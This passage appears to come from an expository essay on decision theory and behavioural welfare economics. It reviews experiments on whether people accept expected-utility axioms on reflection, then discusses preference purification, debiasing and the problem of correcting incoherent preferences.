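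Nielsen and Rehbeck had already found something similar for independence in an online study of 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 per cent too.

Bayle and colleagues ran a new experiment on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, with 451 Americans whom they recruited online and paid according to their decisions. This time, 78 per cent accepted the axiom and 51 per cent accepted its opposite. People who had accepted a rule and then broken it corrected, on average, 21 per cent of their violations of the axiom, but only 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite. The difference is real, but people left most of their violations uncorrected. People online may have paid less attention than students in a laboratory.

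The negative result for independence is more secure than the one for consistency because the online study included hundreds of conflicts with independence. Subjects corrected most of their violations of consistency, and there were only seven conflicts with its opposite to compare them with.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out, but also that people who violate independence are rejecting it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results show how hard it is to choose between these explanations. Ninety per cent of their subjects accepted stochastic dominance as a rule, yet they left almost half of their conflicts with it in place. It is hard to believe that they decided on reflection against a better chance of more money. If people can keep a dominated lottery because they haven't understood the problem, they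 can keep Allais's choices for the same reason.

### Second thoughts about petrol

In the example with three lotteries, the 20 per cent chance of $7 is a decoy. Nobody should choose it, since a 20 per cent chance of $10 is available, but it makes the chance of $10 look good. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect. The tenant showed the same effect by switching to flat B after seeing flat D, which was worse than B in every way.

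In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) tested whether the effect persists when people reconsider their choices. They ran one experiment with 111 people, mostly students, and another with 198 members of the public. Participants had to buy a fixed amount of petrol and could keep any money they didn't spend. They saw the quantity and total price of each offer, but not the price per litre. They had an incentive to choose quickly and could revise their choice as the seconds passed.

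At first, a decoy drew many people to the offer it resembled. Within 20 seconds, this effect had disappeared in one experiment and fallen to about a third of its peak in the other. Part of the decline came from people revising their choices. The rest came from people who made their first choices later and were less affected by the decoy. The effect remained strong only when the two best offers were equally good, so following the decoy did not leave people with a worse offer.

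This supports the view that the tenant made a mistake. But one petrol offer is usually cheaper than another whatever the buyer thinks, so a buyer who changes his choice is correcting an arithmetic error. There may be no correct answer for the tenant to find when he reconsiders the flats.

### Independence in small steps

If independence is hard to understand, people might accept it when someone breaks it into simpler parts. Benjamin and colleagues divided it into six rules and tested them, along with transitivity, on 596 students at Cornell University. The students chose between hypothetical retirement investments and received $40.25 for each session, whatever they chose. They saw the same investments in several forms, such as a two-stage gamble and a single gamble with the same overall chances. Each of the six rules requires people to make the same choice in two of these forms.

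When a student's choices differed, the computer asked whether it made sense for them to differ, and then let the student revise either or both. It also asked about some pairs of choices that already agreed. The 237 students who came back for another session two to four weeks later revised 46 per cent of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9 per cent of the consistent ones, so they were not changing answers merely because they had been asked about them. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 per cent of the possible number to 8.4 per cent, and cycles fell from 38.1 per cent to 5.3 per cent.

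The figure for cycles needs careful interpretation because students removed a cycle by ranking the options in it, and any ranking is transitive, even a random one. They could refuse to rank the options, and did so in 160 out of 591 cases. Their most common explanation was that they didn't know what they preferred, which sounds more like a preferential gap than a defence of cycles.

One of the six rules is directly relevant to Rhoda's change of mind about gambling her £1m. It requires people to make the same choice at a given point whether they decide beforehand or after learning they have reached it. By the end, the students violated this rule in at most 11 per cent of possible cases. This is better evidence for independence than Nielsen and Rehbeck found. But the students' gambles involved only chances of 25 and 50 per cent, so they never had to decide what it was worth to turn a 99 per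 cent chance into a certainty.

One rule concerns choices that follow an earlier decision. Violations of it didn't decline, making up 13.9 per cent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Some students chose differently when the choice was part of a plan in which they had already turned down a guaranteed income. This is close to the dispute over separability, which Gustafsson's money pumps assume. A minority of students seem to have thought that a rejected option still mattered, but it is hard to tell why, because about as many of them became more cautious as became less cautious.

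People can also become more consistent without discovering what they want. If the students had been discovering settled preferences, their final choices in the two sessions should have agreed much more often than their initial ones, but agreement rose only from 68.1 to 72.2 per cent. Of the reasons students gave for revising a choice, 45.7 per cent were that they had made a mistake and 38.4 per cent were that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Students who gave the second reason seem to have constructed a preference during the experiment.

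### Choosing the worse lottery on purpose

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that earlier experiments made the axioms look too good by hiding the reasons for violating them. They give an example based on a 1992 study by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden. The computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and the prizes depend on which of four ranges it falls in:

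| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30. Lottery 1 gives a 62 per cent chance of at least €9, compared with 58 per cent for lottery 2, so lottery 1 is stochastically dominant. But someone who chooses lottery 1 may get nothing when lottery 2 would have paid €30, whereas someone who chooses lottery 2 can miss out on at most €21.

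Whether this justifies choosing lottery 2 depends on how regret grows. If regret is proportional to the money missed, lottery 1 is still better, since the average amount missed is 0.18 × 9 + 0.20 × 30 = €7.62 for lottery 1 and 0.20 × 21 + 0.42 × 9 = €7.98 for lottery 2. If regret grows with the square of the money missed, average regret is about 195 for lottery 1 and 122 for lottery 2, so a person who wants to avoid regret may choose lottery 2. In the 1992 study, which used smaller prizes, 42 per cent of 90 people chose the dominated lottery.

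Herweg and colleagues tested four axioms on 237 people in Bonn, who earned about €26 on average. They adapted Nielsen and Rehbeck's design but left out the control axioms and called the rules "choice assistants". Subjects could see how the prizes of the two lotteries lined up. At the end, each subject reviewed their decisions on each axiom together, whether or not they had violated it.

Far fewer people accepted the rules this time. Dominance was the most widely accepted, at 83 per cent, followed by transitivity at 68 per cent. Only 54 per cent accepted consistency, which here meant treating two lotteries alike if they offered the same chances of the same prizes. Branch independence was accepted by 40 per cent.

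Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the subject finally accepted the axiom and corrected every violation of it, and intentional if the subject finally rejected the axiom and still violated it. A quarter of all cases fitted one of these descriptions, and about 70 per cent of those were intentional. The share was 91 per cent for branch independence but only 45 per cent for dominance, so about half of the people in the dominance cases decided that they had made a mistake, even when given a possible reason for the violation.

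About 45 per cent of the subjects showed a pattern clear enough for the researchers to classify. Of these, 24 per cent never violated an axiom, 24 per cent violated axioms only by mistake, and 52 per cent violated them only intentionally. The last group was less than a quarter of all subjects.

### Why the results differ

Estimates of how often people reject the axioms on reflection depend on which participants researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider a violation only if they had already accepted the axiom. Humphrey and Kruse object that this leaves out the people most likely to reject it. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, to 13 per cent for dominance, 43 per cent for transitivity, 45 per cent for consistency and 63 per cent for branch independence.

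The objection is fair, but including everyone creates a different problem. People can accept a rule and still decline to let it choose for them. They might like making their own choices or, as Nielsen and Rehbeck note, expect to follow the rule without help. Subjects in Bonn left about 90 per cent of their decisions about the axioms unchanged. Someone who declined a rule, broke it without noticing and then clicked through the review would count as an intentional violator. This can't explain all the intentional cases, because in 29 per cent of them the subject had accepted the rule at first and then gave it up.

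The control axioms may also help explain why Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects accepted the real axioms so readily, because a sensible rule looks even better next to an absurd one. But the two experiments explained the rules differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the controls. Without controls, researchers also can't tell how many people would have accepted any rule they were shown.

The way the lotteries were displayed had a large effect on how often people violated dominance. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people a plain list of each lottery's prizes and chances, and none of them chose a dominated lottery. Perhaps the list made dominance easier to see, and the earlier violations were mostly oversights. Or perhaps it removed the reason for regret, because people could no longer see what they would miss. The display mattered much less for the other three axioms, and between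 71 and 87 per cent of the clear violations were still intentional.

### From acceptance to a requirement

In 2010, the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a subjective definition of rationality that makes such experiments relevant. On this definition, a choice is irrational for a person if they would want to change it after someone explained the axioms and showed how the choice violates them. The same choice can therefore be rational for one person and irrational for another. Savage's first answers to Allais were irrational because he wanted to correct them, but the same answers would be rational for someone who listened to Savage's argument and saw nothing to correct.

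This criterion fits the idea that people should be coherent by their own standards, and it stops theorists from declaring that everyone else is wrong. But it is too lenient when people don't understand the explanation. A subject who keeps a dominated lottery because the review screen confused them counts as rational, since they don't want to change their choice.

People can also accept mistaken rules. In Bayle and colleagues' experiment, 78 per cent accepted the independence of irrelevant alternatives and 51 per cent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 per cent accepted both, although the two rules contradict each other. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory study, subjects who had accepted a control axiom changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent of the cases where the two conflicted, but this does not show that rationality required the change.

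The people who deferred to independence were not always the most thoughtful. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested their online participants' ability to resist a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent.

A defender of Gilboa's approach could count only what people accept after careful reflection. This is reasonable as long as "careful" doesn't just mean "ending in agreement with the axioms". We could call reflection careful only if people show that they understand the rule, hear the best case on each side, and give the same answer a few weeks later. None of the experiments meets all these conditions. Transitivity has done fairly well under those that researchers have tried, though less well in Bonn than elsewhere.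 Independence has done worse, particularly when people hear Allais's side.

Careful reflection would also bring the experiments closer to Worsnip's test of incoherence, which concerns people who are fully aware of their attitudes. A subject who has only read an explanation on a screen may not be fully aware of the conflict. Reflection would also help explain why many people accept a rule, violate it and change nothing. Some of them are probably tired. Others may think the rule is good but has exceptions, as Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler suggested in 2009. A person can reasonably like independence as a general policy and still want the certain £1m, but they can't then claim to accept independence as a requirement on all their preferences.

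Even if everyone accepted a rule on reflection, it would not follow that the rule binds them. A gambler may believe that red is due after ten blacks, keep believing it after a week's thought, and convince everyone else at the table, but the belief is still false. Preferences can't be proved wrong in this way unless they are judgements about what is really better, so what people accept on reflection may count for more with preferences than with beliefs.

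How much it matters whether people accept an axiom on reflection depends on the argument for the axiom. Gustafsson's case against cycles does not depend on people accepting transitivity, because a money pump works whether or not its victim accepts it. Savage's case does depend on people accepting the axioms. The experiments give him a good deal of support on cycles, but they also found that many people who understood the case for independence well enough to be moved by it still sided with Allais after hearing his argument.

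## When coherent preferences would depart from desires

Suppose post A, the full professorship, pays £60,000, B pays £66,000, and C, the most junior post, pays £72,000. The professor prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If transitivity is a requirement, he has to change at least one of these preferences, but transitivity alone does not determine which, because reversing any one of them would remove the cycle.

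| Preference he reverses | New ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

Each ranking keeps two of his preferences, so a rule that he should change as little as possible doesn't settle which one he should adopt. Suppose that one step in rank matters to him as much as any other, and one extra £6,000 as much as any other. If a step in rank matters more than £6,000, his ranking should be A, B, C. If it matters less, his ranking should be C, B, A, but the rule excludes that ranking because it reverses two of his preferences. The other two rankings in the table fit neither case. If he adopted B, C, A and extended it to lotteries, he could satisfy every axiom with a ranking that misrepresents what he wants.

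His desires might also support the cycle. Suppose he cares only about rank when pay differs by less than £10,000, but a larger difference in pay outweighs rank. These desires are definite, and they support all three of his preferences. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) describes cases like this, where only inconsistent preferences are faithful to a person's desires, as the hard ones. Anyone who wants to correct the professor's preferences must either call his desires irrational or stop requiring consistency.

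Thoma is mainly concerned with desires that are too vague to determine which coherent preferences to have. Suppose a woman wants a tasteful flat and cares about nothing else. She is choosing from a row of a hundred that runs from tacky to tasteful, each differing from the next by a detail such as a door handle. Like the coffee drinker with her lumps of sugar, she is indifferent between neighbours but prefers the last flat to the first. To make her preferences transitive, she must prefer some flat to its neighbour, and there are 99 places where she could draw the line. Her desire rules out the places near either end but doesn't pick out one in the middle. She could make her idea of good taste more precise, or leave it vague and draw an arbitrary line when choosing.

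### Preferences without the errors

Economists who advise governments often have to judge what would be good for people they have never met, usually by asking how far those people get what they prefer. This is difficult when a person's own choices conflict. Many behavioural economists treat such conflicts as errors and try to work out what the person would have preferred without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this "preference purification", a term they take from Hausman, who defends the practice.

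Sometimes the error is obvious. If two companies sell the same electricity and a household picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, it would clearly rather have paid less. In other cases the error is much harder to identify. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Already owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

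The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggest a general answer. They are the best-known advocates of nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented. They want to make people better off by those people's own standards, and they appeal to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

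Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a human being as an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them through inattention, miscalculation and weakness of will. They know of no psychological evidence for such an agent. Slow, reflective thinking, which psychologists call "System 2" and some people might identify with the inner agent, evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and seems to help it with difficult problems. There is therefore little reason to expect slow thinking to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

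### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who eats in a cafeteria that serves cream cake and fruit. Joe takes whichever is at the front of the counter, and would pay slightly more for it. The director wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's real preference, so she needs to know what he would choose if he made no errors.

SuperReasoner is Joe with exceptional intelligence, memory and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. But there may be no formula for weighing enjoyment against health, and without one he can't work out which is better. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whichever is at the front of the display. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by following that inclination, so his choices may depend on how the food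 is displayed even though he has made no mistake.

SuperReasoner's preferences may depend on the food's position too, if he thinks of his options as "the cake at the front" and "the fruit at the back". Hausman would reply that position is irrelevant to an overall evaluation, so it can't make the cake better. In that case SuperReasoner has no preference between the cake and the fruit, even though he still has to eat something.

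Insisting that a rational person must have complete preferences wouldn't help the director. SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference, perhaps by tossing a coin, and nothing about Joe determines how the coin would land.

The example works only if Joe's desires leave the choice open. If Joe cared far more about his health than about cake, SuperReasoner would take the fruit wherever it was. So purification can succeed for some people and some choices, but its defenders can't assume that everyone has a hidden preference.

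### Purification without an inner agent

The best reply is that the director can purify Joe's preferences without assuming an inner agent, by asking what he would prefer if his attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to his present ones. Thoma considers it more plausible to think of purified preferences in roughly this way, as the preferences people ought to have given their own desires and commitments. Suppose Joe is trying to lower his cholesterol, knows that cream cake won't help, and regrets eating it every time. The director then has good reason to think he would be better off with the fruit, even without a theory of how his mind works.

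This answers the psychological objection, but Joe's attitudes could become coherent in more than one way. He could stop eating cake or stop caring about his cholesterol. His regret is a reason to think the first change would suit him better. If he had no regrets and no particular plans for his health, the director would have no basis for choosing between the two changes.

Thoma calls the underlying mistake the precision fallacy. Even if Joe ought to have a coherent preference between cake and fruit, it doesn't follow that there is one particular preference he ought to have. His desires may permit either preference, and until he settles on one, it may be indeterminate whether cake or fruit is better for him. An official who steers him away from cake may therefore be correcting a choice that was never against his interests. Thoma suspects that such officials often rely on their own values,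 and notes that advocates of nudging tend to assume people really prefer the healthier option.

Fanciullo also worries, in *On Sense and Preference*, that a perfectly rational version of Joe might have quite different interests, so giving Joe what that person would prefer might leave him indifferent or even upset him. Hausman can answer this worry because he regards preferences only as evidence of what is good for people, so the director could weigh the purified preference alongside other evidence. She could also break a tie by pointing out that good health usually benefits people. But then she would be relying on her own view of what is good for people, which purification was supposed to make unnecessary.

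Another option is to leave some pairs unranked. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that economists should say one thing is better for a person than another only if the person's choice between them doesn't depend on irrelevant circumstances. Economists can first set aside choices people made when they couldn't properly take in the information. If Joe always takes fruit over stale bread, the theory ranks fruit above bread for him, but it doesn't rank fruit and cake. Infante and colleagues find this rather unhelpful. Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, defends the approach against Sugden's criticism. The approach doesn't settle how the director should arrange her counter, but if Joe's desires really leave the matter open, no fact about Joe could settle it.

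Infante and colleagues propose something more modest, which they call regularisation. A planner who needs a consistent model can adjust people's answers to fit it, just as an economist mapping unemployment might assign a single address to someone with two homes, without claiming to have discovered where that person really lives. Sugden argues that regularisation makes public decision-makers' value judgements explicit, whereas talk of true preferences disguises those judgements as facts.

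### Treating caution as a bias

There are also two obvious ways to make Allais's choices coherent. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C can keep the first preference and switch to preferring C to D, which is the more cautious option, or keep the second and switch to preferring B to A.

Infante and colleagues describe how Savage made his preferences consistent. He asked himself whether he would exchange a gift of $500,000 for a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept his preference for the certain prize in the first choice and switched to the more cautious gamble in the second. They point out that he had only added a third choice to the two he already had, and happened to trust his answer to it more. Rhoda would have accepted the exchange, so by Savage's method she would keep D and switch to B.

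Some economists have a general method for such cases. Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed it in 2001 for professionals such as a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments, but the answers violate expected utility theory. The method has two steps:

1. Fit the answers to cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's model. This separates the patient's utilities from the extra weight the patient gives to losses and to certain probabilities.
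2. Discard the extra weights, keep the utilities, and choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, calls this "debiasing" and argues against it. The argument also applies to models like Rhoda's, which weight probabilities but don't treat losses differently from gains. If Rhoda stops squaring the probabilities, she has the same preferences as Eulalie, so the method reverses her preference for A over B. But she could also satisfy the axioms by becoming more cautious in the second choice. If £5m had a utility of 1.05 instead of 2, A would be worth 1 and B 0.995, while C would be worth 0.11 and D 0.105. She would then prefer A to B and C to D. Either change reverses one of her two preferences, and the method always makes the less cautious change.

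Thoma argues against this with the example of the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally, however many he has already eaten. He prefers 47 cookies for certain to a gamble with an even chance of 100 or none, and is indifferent between the gamble and 45 cookies. His cousin also values every cookie equally, but she is indifferent between the gamble and 50 cookies, so she prefers it to 47. Both can satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If no cookies have a utility of 0 and 100 cookies have a utility of 1, then 45 cookies have a utility of 0.5 for him, and 50 have a utility of 0.5 for her. His utilities therefore reflect his caution as well as how much he likes cookies. Neither of them seems irrational, and making him choose like his cousin would not help him.

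Debiasing does much the same to Rhoda. It treats all her caution as an error, as though she had tried to maximise the average and failed. Infante and colleagues also ask where the error is supposed to be. People who face Allais's gambles know that the chance of getting nothing is 1 per cent, because the experimenter tells them.

The method may also discard something the patient wants. Thoma considers two people who make the same choices. One cares only about money, while the other also cares about having no chance of a loss. The same model fits both, so the doctor can't tell from their choices alone which of them loses something when the weights are removed.

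Thoma would prefer the doctor to use the expected utility model that best fits the patient's actual choices among gambles. This preserves more of the patient's caution, and works well if there are many choices to fit. With only Allais's two choices, both repairs fit equally well, so the doctor still has no basis for choosing between them.

### Four principles that can't all hold

Joe's case also creates a problem for the basic principles of welfare economics. *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) states four of these principles as axioms. It uses "context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but that the theorist considers irrelevant to the person's welfare.

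- Normative individualism: one option can be better for a person than another only if the person would choose it in some context, and it is better if the person would choose it in every context.
- Choice context-independence: people make the same choice in every context.
- Normative context-independence: what is better for a person is the same in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: in each context, the better option is the one the person chooses there.

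If the first two hold, the other two follow. When someone always makes the same choice, it doesn't matter which principle an economist uses to infer what is good for them. But Joe takes whichever is at the front, cake or fruit. Consumer sovereignty implies that whichever he takes is better for him in that context, while normative context-independence requires the same one to be better both times. Normative individualism can't resolve the conflict, because he chooses each of them in some context.

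Purifiers keep normative context-independence and give up consumer sovereignty. Someone who thinks Joe should have what he chooses does the opposite. One could try to keep both by treating cake at the front and cake at the back as different options, but this requires a reason to think that position matters to Joe. The same kind of redescription made Herb's preferences among shares transitive.

### Tests for a better choice

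Economists could avoid some of these disputes if they could reliably identify bad choices. If one of two conflicting choices rested on a misunderstanding, they could ignore that one and go by the other. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if a planner would have chosen differently with the same information, full knowledge of the person's objectives and a perfect ability to pursue them. An improvable choice need not be a mistake, since taking a shortcut to save effort can be sensible.

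Experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions compared three tests. The first measures whether people understand their options, the second how confident they are in their choice, and the third whether the same pattern appears in similar problems that have a right answer.

For example, people chose between $23 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $30. Another version cut both chances to a fifth, leaving a 20 per cent chance of $23 or a 16 per cent chance of $30. Many people are more willing to take the riskier option in the second version, which violates independence in much the same way as Allais's choices. The matching problem looked similar but involved no risk and had a right answer. Every ticket in one bag paid $23 and every ticket in the other paid 0.8 × $30, or $24, so anyone who chose the first bag made a mistake.

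The tests disagreed about whether errors explain people's caution over small sums and their violations of independence. The test of understanding gave no evidence that they do, but it also missed many of the plain mistakes in the problems without risk, so it may have missed errors in the risky choices too. The pattern test implied that both the caution and the violations came from improvable choices, while the confidence test implied that the lack of caution and the lack of violations came from improvable choices.

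Bernheim and colleagues then looked at why. People often said they lacked confidence because they didn't know whether they would win or because they liked the two options about equally. Neither reason is a sign of a bad choice. The matching patterns largely disappeared among people who understood that the riskless problems involved no risk. These results weaken the case for treating caution as an error, but they don't show that cautious choices are free of error.

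Even a much better test might not identify the right way to correct someone's preferences. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove that someone who understood all the consequences and chose well by their own objectives should have had different ones. If Rhoda understands every gamble and each of her choices is what she wants, her preferences still violate independence, but there is no error for a test to detect.

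### Three policies for the professor

Suppose the professor does ignore pay differences below £10,000. He could put coherence first by adopting one of the rankings in the table and keeping to it. The dean could then no longer charge him for going round in a circle, but his ranking would not reflect his desires. For instance, if he chose A, B, C, he would turn down an extra £12,000 that he wants more than the higher rank.

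He could put fidelity to his desires first and keep the cycle. If a preference is whatever the agent's own reasons support, as Thoma proposes, all three of his preferences may be correct. But they can't guide him when all three posts are available, and he is still vulnerable to the upfront money pump. Fidelity is less of a problem for someone whose desires are only vague, because it requires a preferential gap instead of a cycle, and that person can avoid a loss by planning ahead.

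The remaining policy is to adjust both his preferences and his desires until they agree. He might notice that the £12,000 he cares about consists of two differences of £6,000 that he ignores. He could then decide that £6,000 matters and rank the posts C, B, A. Or he could decide that he had given the £12,000 too much weight, and rank them A, B, C. Either way, his ranking would be coherent and he could explain it by what he wants.

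But he may have changed what he wanted by thinking about it, like some of the students at Cornell, rather than found out what he wanted all along. He could have reached either ranking, and which one he reached might depend on which comparison he thought about first. This is a minor problem for a man who is deciding for himself and is content with the result. It is a bigger problem for someone deciding on his behalf, who can't change his desires for him. If the dean had to assign him a post without asking him, she could consult his preferences, but she would have to take responsibility for the choice herself.
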